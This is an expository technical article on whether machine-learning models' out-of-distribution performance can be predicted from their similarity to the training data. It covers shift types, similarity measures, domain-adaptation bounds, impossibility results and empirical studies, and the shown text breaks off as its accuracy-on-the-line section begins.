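# Whether out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning can be predicted from statistical similarity to training data

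## What out-of-distribution generalisation and statistical similarity mean

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable parameters, which a training procedure fits to examples. In supervised learning, the best-studied case, each example pairs an input, such as an X-ray image, with a correct label, such as "pneumonia". Generalisation is the model's success on inputs outside the training set. It is called in-distribution (ID) if those inputs come from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source. A common view, the similarity hypothesis, is that models do better on data that resemble their training data, and that this resemblance explains their performance. The hypothesis is hard to assess because "different", "resemble" and "predict" each have several meanings.

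The training distribution P is the probability distribution that produces the training pairs of input x and label y. The target distribution Q produces the pairs that the model meets in use. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are in-distribution, but requests from ordinary users are out-of-distribution (OOD), even if they differ only in how often certain words occur. By this strict definition, nearly every real use of a model is OOD to some degree, so knowing only that data are OOD is little help in predicting how hard they will be for the model.

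Developers usually test a model by setting aside a random part of the data, training on the rest, and computing the average error on the held-out part. As the number of held-out examples grows, this average approaches the model's true expected error under P. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. This estimate applies only to P, because the calculation uses no data from Q. A model can also generalise poorly when there is no shift. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes networks that learn addition modulo a prime from a random part of the table of sums. They can fit every sum they have seen and still fail for a long time on the missing entries, which come from the same distribution.

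A model can score lower on data from a new source than on held-out data from the sources it was trained on. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model rates a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers of X-ray classifiers often test only on images from the population that supplied the training set.

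### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the correct label for each input stays the same. A new hospital may use a scanner that produces brighter images, but a radiologist would still give each image the same diagnosis. A driving system trained on daytime pictures and then used at night faces the same kind of change.

A concept shift changes the correct label, or its probability, for a given input. This happened in the pneumonia data. Mount Sinai labelled an X-ray positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two institutions applied, so the same image could be positive at one hospital and negative at another. Missing information has a similar effect. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on Californian census records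 to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, then tested them on records from Puerto Rico. People with the same schooling and occupation earn different amounts in the two places, and the records leave out the local economy. Across this and other tabular tasks, they found 169 pairs of source and target where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of those pairs. They expect concept shift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

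In a subpopulation shift, groups that were all present in training change their proportions. Of the portable X-rays at Mount Sinai with a recorded department, 28,841 came from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department. If a model were right on 90% of the ward images and 60% of the emergency ones, its accuracy would be about 88% overall but would fall to 60% if it were used only in the emergency department. Anyone who has measured accuracy for each group can calculate the accuracy for new proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test datasets with real-world shifts, reports a similar gap for a model that classifies land use from satellite images, which was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. It distinguishes subpopulation shift from a shift to an entirely new domain, such as a hospital that supplied no training data.

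Real changes of setting mix these types, and authors don't agree on the names. For example, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also uses "concept shift" when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox, even though this adds a new class and doesn't change how the old ones are labelled.

Much of the damage from a distribution shift comes from spurious correlations, which are correlations between features and the label that hold in the training data but not in general. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition. Let a be an attribute, such as a mark in the corner of an image, and x_core the features that bear on the label y. The correlation between a and y is spurious if P(a | y, x_core) is far larger than P(a | x_core) in the training data but equal to it in the test data. Given x_core, the label therefore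 helps predict the attribute in training but not in testing.

The X-ray study tested this directly. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, and technicians at each site placed metal tokens in the picture in their own way. A rule that ignored the images and scored patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score was 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be due to chance.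 The model got its higher held-out score by using differences between the two hospitals, which didn't help it in Indiana.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the division into covariate and concept shift breaks down for target inputs outside the support of the training distribution P (roughly, the region where training inputs can occur). The probability of a label given such an input has no fixed value under P, so the data cannot be used to tell whether it has changed. They instead compare each target input with nearby training inputs, which makes similarity part of the definition of the shift.

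For large models trained on web data, it is also hard in practice to tell which inputs are OOD. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) observes that such models are trained in several stages, each with its own distribution, and that outsiders often cannot see the data from the first and largest stage. An input can be OOD for one stage but familiar from another. *OODBench* (2026) calls the boundary between ID and OOD ill-defined for models that learn from images and text together.

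### Measures of similarity

Four families of measure recur in the literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions by their probabilities:

D(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

The KL divergence D(Q‖P) is zero when the distributions match and grows as Q puts weight where P has little. If 80% of the training X-rays come from portable scanners and 20% from fixed ones, while a new hospital uses each for half its images, then D(Q‖P) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223. Swapping P and Q gives 0.193, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the training data contained no images from fixed scanners, D(Q‖P) would be infinite. The calculation uses neither the labels nor the model, so it gives 0.223 both for a network that examines the lungs and for one that looks for the metal token, even though the two may perform very differently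 at the new hospital.

For whole images nobody knows p(x) and q(x), and estimating them is hard. One alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, an idea that the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces to Friedman in 2004. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), Lopez-Paz and Oquab label the items of one dataset 0 and those of the other 1, shuffle them together, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers from each dataset, accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference, while higher accuracy means the distributions differ.

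A classifier can separate two datasets by any feature, including features that a diagnostic model never uses, so its accuracy doesn't show how far the datasets differ in ways that affect that model. In the pneumonia study, a network correctly identified the hospital system for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of Indiana's. Yet when the diagnostic models were moved to Indiana data, AUC fell by 0.025 for the model trained on NIH data, 0.046 for the model trained on Mount Sinai data, and 0.116 for the model trained on both. Only the last fall was statistically significant.

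Nearest-neighbour measures can be computed for a single input. A model represents each input as a vector, called its embedding, and the measure is the distance from a new input's embedding to that of the closest training example. These distances can also be averaged over a dataset. The result depends on which model supplies the embedding. A molecule may have a new composition but an embedding close to those of training examples, which is why chemists distinguish statistically OOD inputs from representationally OOD ones.

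For language models, perplexity is a common proxy for similarity to the training data. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Computing perplexity doesn't require the training text, so it can be used even when a company keeps that text secret. But it measures similarity only indirectly. A repetitive legal form can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict, even if nothing like it was in the training data.

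### What it means to predict performance

Predicting a model's error on new data can mean bounding it, estimating it, or ranking models by it. A bound guarantees that the error will not exceed some value, usually the error on familiar data plus a term for the shift in distribution. An estimate gives a value for the error itself. A ranking requires only a score that rises and falls with the error.

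Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. If three models have true OOD accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a method estimates 75%, 85% and 95%, it ranks them perfectly but every estimate is 15 points too high. If the true accuracies are 69%, 70% and 71%, and the estimates are 71%, 70% and 69%, every estimate is within 2 points but the ranking is reversed. A guarantee that the error is at most 60% would hold for all six models but be of little help in choosing between them. Researchers therefore judge accuracy estimates by their average gap from the true accuracy, and scores by how well they correlate with it, across models or test sets. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares ten prediction methods on 1,444 trained models, notes that more of the earlier work produces scores than accuracy estimates.

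It also matters what information went into a claimed prediction. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field by whether the evaluator has labelled target data, unlabelled target data, or no target data. With only training data, an evaluator has nothing to measure similarity to, but can still study properties of the model, such as its stability under small changes, or make conditional claims about shifts of a given size.

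All the similarity measures can be computed from unlabelled target inputs, though all except perplexity also require some access to the training data. These inputs do not reveal a concept shift. If a hospital adopts a stricter rule for diagnosing pneumonia while its patients and scanners stay the same, the KL divergence between old and new images is zero and a classifier cannot tell them apart, but the model's accuracy still changes. Any prediction from inputs alone therefore assumes something about the labels, which is one reason Arjovsky calls OOD generalisation unsolvable without assumptions about the task.

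Having some labelled data from the target distribution makes accuracy there much easier to estimate. If the true accuracy is 80%, 200 randomly chosen labelled cases give an estimate with a standard error under 3 percentage points, without any theory of similarity. Liu and colleagues also found that a small labelled sample from the target was very useful in practice.

I suspect much of the disagreement comes from skipping these distinctions.

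Two researchers can disagree about whether OOD performance is predictable and both be right, because they may be trying to predict different things from different data. One may rank image models with the help of unlabelled target photographs, while the other may find that no useful bound follows from training data alone.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Critics of machine learning often say that models "merely interpolate" their training data. For a single variable the meaning is clear: a point between the smallest and largest training values is interpolation, and a point beyond them is extrapolation. The usual extension to many variables relies on the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points with non-negative weights that sum to one. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. (A separate usage, in which a model "interpolates"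 when its training error is zero, has nothing to do with where new points lie.)

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that on this definition interpolation almost never happens with realistic data. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points tends to one if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. For the 784 pixels of an image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it is about 10^115, while the training set has 50,000 images. These figures only indicate scale, because the theorem applies to an idealised distribution in the limit of large d.

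Real images don't fill a ball, and they vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The paper argues that they can still fall outside the training hull, because what matters is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A curve, for example, has one intrinsic dimension but can wind through hundreds of others. Replacing pixels with a network's embeddings doesn't make interpolation likely either, unless very few dimensions are kept. The paper tested this with randomly chosen dimensions of the 512-dimensional embeddings from a pretrained image network. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 90% of test images lay inside the training hull with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

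These test images were in-distribution, so extrapolation in the hull sense is not the same as OOD generalisation, a distinction that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made. Networks also do well on such images, so lying outside the hull cannot by itself explain failure. Balestriero and colleagues call for a geometric definition of extrapolation that is related to performance.

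Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the headline but comes fairly close to that request. He compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that reduces data to a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data. Whether a model interpolates therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Compression can also mislead. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and showed that common methods for drawing data in two dimensions place many of them inside it.

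With 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images fell outside the convex hull of the training images, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example. Distance predicted errors better. The networks usually classified images close to a training example correctly, even outside the hull, and misclassified distant images more often, even inside it. The pattern was less consistent for the weakest models, and all the networks were small. "Mere interpolation" can therefore be restated as a testable claim about distance, provided the space and the distance measure are specified. However, his test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the result doesn't show whether distance still predicts errors when the distribution changes.

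## What learning theory proves about similarity and error

Distance to the training data can predict errors while the distribution stays the same. Since the mid-2000s, learning theorists have studied what similarity can guarantee about error once the distribution changes. Their best-known result is an upper bound on a classifier's error in a new setting. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gave the bound its standard form. One term measures how similar the training (source) inputs are to the new (target) inputs. Another term, λ, depends on the target labels and often determines whether the bound is useful.

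### The Ben-David bound

The bound covers classifiers that output 0 or 1 and belong to a fixed set H, the hypothesis class. H might contain all straight-line boundaries, or every setting of one network's parameters. Let ε_P(h) be the probability that classifier h gets a source input wrong, and ε_Q(h) the same for a target input. Then for every h in H:

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here d(P, Q) is the HΔH-divergence. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs in H. If some pair disagrees on 5% of source images and 25% of target images, the divergence is at least 0.4. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled inputs, because disagreement between classifiers doesn't depend on the true labels.

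Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues chose this measure over a plain distance between distributions because nobody can estimate the plain distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it also counts differences on which no classifier in H could make a mistake. In practice, researchers approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, much as in the two-sample tests described earlier. If the best such classifier gets 10% of each group wrong, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, on a scale from 0 to 2.

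The last term, λ, is the error of the best single classifier on both distributions together:

λ = min over h in H of [ ε_P(h) + ε_Q(h) ]

If the classifier with the lowest combined error misclassifies 3% of source images and 5% of target images, λ is 0.08. Measuring λ requires labelled target data because its definition includes the target error, ε_Q. Researchers usually assume that λ is small.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h gets a target input wrong, either h* gets it wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_Q(h) is at most ε_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(P, Q). They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

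With a source error of 0.05, a divergence of 0.3 and λ of 0.08, the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.28. It could still be 0.05 or lower, so a large divergence doesn't show that a model will fail.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds a further term to the bound, which depends on the VC dimension of H (the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way). With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.19 for a VC dimension of 1 and about 5.6 for a VC dimension of 1,000. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the larger value makes the bound uninformative. Modern networks usually have VC dimensions far above 1,000.

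### Similar inputs with opposite labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example that shows how much can depend on λ. In it, n target points and n source points alternate along a line, starting with a target point. Every source point is labelled 0 and every target point is labelled 1. H contains the threshold classifiers, which assign 1 to points left of some cut-off and 0 to points right of it.

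Two thresholds disagree only on the points between their cut-offs. Because the two kinds of point alternate, that interval contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other. Each point has probability 1/n, so the largest difference between the two rates of disagreement is 1/n. The divergence is twice that difference, or 2/n.

As the cut-off moves from left to right, each target point it passes lowers the target error by 1/n, and each source point raises the source error by 1/n. The points alternate, starting with a target point, so the sum of the two errors starts at 1 and then alternates between 1 − 1/n and 1. Its minimum, λ, is therefore 1 − 1/n.

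The classifier that answers 0 everywhere is right on every source point and wrong on every target point, and the bound is 0 + 1/n + (1 − 1/n) = 1.

| n | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |

As n grows, the two sets of inputs become almost impossible to separate with a threshold, yet the classifier still mislabels every target point. Other similarity measures don't predict this error either. With 500 points of each kind between 0 and 1, every target point is about 0.001 from a source point, and all but one lie inside the convex hull of the source points. The KL divergence D(Q‖P) is infinite here, but it would also be infinite if the target labels were all 0 and the classifier made no mistakes.

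A richer hypothesis class doesn't lower the bound. If H also contained a classifier that outputs 1 on exactly the target points, λ would be zero. But that classifier disagrees with the all-0 classifier on every target point and on no source point, so the divergence would be at its maximum of 2, and the bound would still be 1.

### What no algorithm can do without target labels

The bound applies to any classifier in H, however it was learned. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that, in general, an algorithm can't avoid the problem by also using the unlabelled target inputs. They considered three assumptions: a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, meaning that each input has the same label in the training and target data.

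- Covariate shift with a small divergence is not enough.
- Covariate shift with a small λ is not enough.
- A small divergence with a small λ is enough, even for an algorithm that just minimises its error on the source.

For any algorithm without target labels, and any amount of data, there is a case that satisfies both assumptions but gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of having a target error of 50% or more. Covariate shift, the assumption practitioners invoke most often, does not help in the worst case.

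The interleaved points prove the claim about small divergence. Suppose the algorithm can't see the target labels, which are either all 1 or all 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases, since no input occurs in both source and target. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. Each of the classifier's predictions on a target point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

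For small λ the authors used another construction, which also exposes a weakness in a popular remedy. Reweighting gives source examples more influence where target inputs are common. Suppose the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, while all target inputs lie above 0.9. The threshold with the lowest source error has its cut-off at 0.7, so it answers 0 on the whole target. Reweighting concentrates on the source examples above 0.9 and answers 1 instead. If the target labels are 1, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero. If they are 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%. λ is only 0.2 in one case and 0.1 in the other, and nothing in the available data tells them apart. (To keep covariate shift true in both cases, the proof interleaves source and target points above 0.9.)

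More data may not help much either. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied covariate shift under much stronger assumptions, including a small class of classifiers that contains a perfect one for the target. The total number of examples a learner needs still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, though, which are often easy to collect.

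Recent work extends the argument to prediction sets, which are lists of labels guaranteed to include the right one with, say, 90% probability. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that, without labelled target data or structural assumptions, such sets must be nearly vacuous in the worst case. For example, if the true diagnosis is equally likely to be any of ten diseases, a list that contains it 90% of the time must average at least nine entries. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly concludes that efficient guarantees for each class require some restriction on how target labels depend on inputs.

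These are worst-case results, and a given problem may be much easier. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives a way to measure a problem's difficulty, based on how uncertain the target labels remain after a learner has seen all the data. The paper's lower bound on error rises with this uncertainty. Computing the uncertainty requires a prior over possible labelling rules, so this approach also depends on an assumption about the labels.

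### Making the two distributions look alike

The Ben-David bound suggests training a network to make its representations of source and target inputs indistinguishable while keeping its source error low. Domain-adversarial networks do this by training the representation against a second network, which is trained to distinguish source from target inputs. This reduces the source-error and divergence terms of the bound, but it can increase λ.

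Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case where matching the inputs raises λ from 0 to 1, its maximum. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both, so λ is 0. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both uniform between 0 and 1, but the source then has label 1 in the upper half and the target has it in the lower half. For any classifier that uses the shifted inputs, the source and target errors add up to exactly 1. λ is therefore 1, and any reduction in source error raises target error by the same amount.

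Unequal label proportions can cause errors even without such a contrived shift. In the X-ray study, pneumonia was 33 percentage points more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. If a representation made the two sets of images identically distributed, any classifier using it would diagnose pneumonia at the same rate in both, so its error rates at the two hospitals would add up to at least 33 points. Zhao and colleagues proved a looser, general lower bound of this kind, which is about 8 points for these two hospitals.

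They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images whose label proportions differ. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes more generally that matching the inputs can't create label information missing from the source.

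### Induction and the choice of hypotheses

The difficulty is much older than machine learning. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies conclusions that go beyond past experience. He argued that no logical proof can justify them, and that appealing to the past success of such inferences would be circular (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Problem of Induction*).

Nelson Goodman made the puzzle more precise in 1946 with the invented word "grue". *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) defines it as green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally well. Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is needlessly complicated by arguing that "green" would be the complicated term for people whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (the reverse),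 since they would need a date to define it.

Aaronson and colleagues give an example for image classifiers. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog. A network might learn to recognise cats and dogs, or it might learn a rule that does the same when that pixel is red but swaps the two answers when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a network can represent one almost as easily as the other. Practitioners expect the network to learn the first rule, but standard learning theory doesn't justify that expectation.

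The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s give the sceptical argument a mathematical form. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an algorithm that predicts each morning for three days, from the previous days, whether the oatmeal at breakfast will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. If all histories are equally likely, no algorithm, including any that learns from experience, does better on average than a coin toss.

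The argument depends on treating the histories as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because past days then carry no information about future ones. They accept the weaker conclusion that every procedure mapping data to predictions has an inductive bias. Many standard algorithms take this bias as an explicit input, in the form of a hypothesis class, and can be proved to do well relative to that class. The Ben-David bound is conditional in the same way, since it is informative only if H contains a classifier that performs well on both distributions.

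Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that real problems are very unlike a uniform random draw from all possible problems. At most about one in 500,000 bit strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more, yet real datasets compress a great deal. Networks also seem to favour simple patterns. When the researchers turned tables of data, such as airline delay records, into pictures, networks designed for photographs still generalised well enough on them for non-trivial guarantees. Language models favoured simple number sequences even before training.

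This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems but only a partial answer to the problem of distribution shift, and the paper distinguishes the two. A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong rule, such as one that detects the hospital instead of the pneumonia.

### Networks with a known bias

Someone who knows a learner's inductive bias well enough can predict what it will do far from its training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this for plain networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Outside the range of the training data, their predictions quickly become linear along any line leading away from the origin. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there explained over 99% of the variance in every case. The paper also proves the result for very wide two-layer networks, where the slope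 of the predictions approaches a constant at a rate proportional to one over the distance from the origin.

Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. If it continues at the curve's slope at x = 1, it will predict 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and the error will grow as x increases. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

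Neural networks could predict linear functions accurately at any distance from the training data, provided that the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. In an idealised setting, a network can learn a linear function of 10 variables exactly and everywhere from 20 well-chosen examples. Errors were much larger when one variable was constant in training or when some variables only took values of one sign. Xu and colleagues connect this with spurious correlations, such as camels appearing only in deserts, where the training data lack some combinations of features and so don't determine how the network should extend to them.

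Distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to these networks' errors, which depend on whether the true function continues in the way that the network does. Designers can sometimes make the two match. In the paper's experiments, graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them, were given tasks such as finding shortest paths. They could handle graphs of unseen sizes and structures when the architecture or the inputs already contained the task's non-linear steps, such as taking a minimum. The designer has to know those steps or find them by trying many models. The bias alone is enough to predict the network's output, but predicting its error also requires knowledge of the true function.

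### Testing the bound on 12,000 networks

A loose bound can still rank models correctly. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested whether this one does in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three datasets, each divided into several environments: handwritten digits at different angles, photographs from different collections, and pictures in different styles, such as cartoons and sketches. Each classifier was trained on some environments and tested on the others. They then computed the terms of the bound from each classifier's embeddings and measured their rank correlation with target error.

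With λ included, the two versions of the bound that use the HΔH-divergence reached correlations of about 0.5. But λ uses the target labels, and without λ the correlations fell to 0.14 and 0.15. For a version with a simpler divergence, removing λ lowered the correlation from 0.22 to 0.03.

The bounds were loose because the divergence was large, meaning that a simple classifier could usually tell source embeddings from target embeddings. Yet λ was mostly small, so a single rule could usually classify both accurately. The paper illustrates this with two clouds of points, far apart, that the same straight line divides correctly into classes. The gap makes the clouds easy to tell apart but doesn't affect how well the line classifies the points.

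Other measures did better. The table gives rank correlations with target error for each measure alone and for each measure combined with source error. The combinations use either one formula for all environments or a separate formula for each one.

| Measure | Alone | With source error, one formula | With source error, separate formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.71 | – | – |
| Entropy of predictions on the target | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
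| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| HΔH-divergence (one source) | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.77 |

Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many labels, so it measures the model's uncertainty rather than similarity itself. It needs only unlabelled target inputs. Entropy did better than source error overall only because of the rotated digits, and source error did better on the other two datasets.

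Maximum mean discrepancy is a true similarity measure, which compares the average embeddings of two datasets after a non-linear transformation. Vedantam and colleagues list it among the good predictors, but it was weak alone, and adding it to source error in a single formula for all environments made the prediction worse. It helped only when they fitted a separate formula for each environment, which requires known target errors. Similarity was therefore informative about error in these experiments, but the right weight for it differed between shifts, and someone facing a new shift wouldn't know which weight to use. Source error predicted well by itself, an early sign of the pattern known as accuracy on the line.

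### Newer theory

One way to tighten the bound is to compare the classifiers in H only with the trained model h, instead of with each other. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) describes a search for a simple critic, such as a linear classifier on the same embeddings, that agrees with h on the source and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. If even the best critic disagrees little with h on the target, h's target error should be low. This assumes that h's error rises no more from source to target than its disagreement with the critic does. A successor, *ODD* (2025), also accounts for where the source and target overlap.

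*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar quantity, tied to the learned classifier h:

disc(h) = max over f in F of ( Pr_Q[h ≠ f] − Pr_P[h ≠ f] )

Here F is a class of possible labelling functions. This discrepancy can be small even when two other classifiers in F, which nobody intends to use, disagree far more often on the target than on the source.

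A second line of work lets the learner decline to predict. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm examines the unlabelled target inputs and either rejects them all or outputs a classifier with a guarantee on its target error. It must accept when the inputs come from the training distribution, so it can't avoid errors by always rejecting. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms of this kind for some simple networks, including those with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) relates this all-or-nothing choice to a setting where the learner can abstain on individual inputs.

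Declining to predict helps with shifts that are visible in the inputs, but when a learner accepts the data, the standard guarantee is only that its error will be near opt + λ, where opt is the lowest source error in the class. For the 500 interleaved points, opt is 0 and λ is 0.998, so a learner could accept them and be wrong on every one, and its error would still be within 0.002 of opt + λ.

Some theorists have studied learning from many sources instead of one. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies how many environments, drawn at random from a family, a learner must see to do well across the family. This number depends on a property of the family and of H called the domain shattering dimension, which is small when the environments are close in a refined version of the Ben-David divergence. Closeness is therefore sufficient for learning from few environments,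 though the theory doesn't assume it.

In the sparsity theory of Aaronson and colleagues, the source and target distributions need to be similar only in the relevant features. The theory assumes that inputs come as n separate features and that both the true rule f and the learned rule h use at most k of them. If the two distributions agree on the features that f or h uses, then, given enough training examples, any such h that fits them all will also have a low error on the target, even if every other feature changes completely. The number of examples needed grows with k log n, so not knowing in advance which features matter adds relatively few. For 10 relevant features among a million, k ln n is only about 138.

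If h ignores the red pixel, the theorem's guarantee still holds when the pixel turns yellow, although the Ben-David divergence may then be at its maximum. If h uses the pixel, the guarantee no longer applies, because a feature that h relies on has changed. The same distinction applies to the metal tokens in the X-rays. It also offers a reply to Goodman, since "green" depends on one feature of an emerald, its colour, while "grue" depends on both the colour and the date. This reply assumes that the world comes divided into features of the right kind, which Goodman's imagined speakers would dispute. The theorem also extends to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, whichever coordinates describe it, and this partly answers the objection.

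To apply the theorem, an evaluator has to know which features matter. They can in principle inspect h, but f is unknown because it is what the learner was meant to find. When no rule in the class is perfect, the bound again includes λ. The target error is then at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where ε is a small tolerance and r measures how well the source covers the target on the relevant features, with 1 for a perfect match. If opt is 0.02, λ is 0.05 and r is 0.5, the bound is 0.14 plus the tolerance. An evaluator can estimate opt from source data, but estimating λ still requires target labels.

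## How far accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

In experiments by Vedantam and colleagues, a model's error on its source data predicted its error on new data better than any similarity measure did. In a larger comparison, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021, *Accuracy on the Line*) trained more than 3,000 models and found a much tighter relationship. Under many distribution shifts, a model's accuracy on held-out ID data almost determines its OOD accuracy, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. This is some of the best evidence that OOD performance is predictable, although the predictor is the model's own accuracy and not the similarity of the data.

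### The linear trend

Miller and colleagues took pairs of datasets, trained many models on the first of each pair, and tested every model on held-out examples from both. The models ranged from modern neural networks to random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. In one pair, the first dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the second was CIFAR-10.2, which researchers later made by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could.

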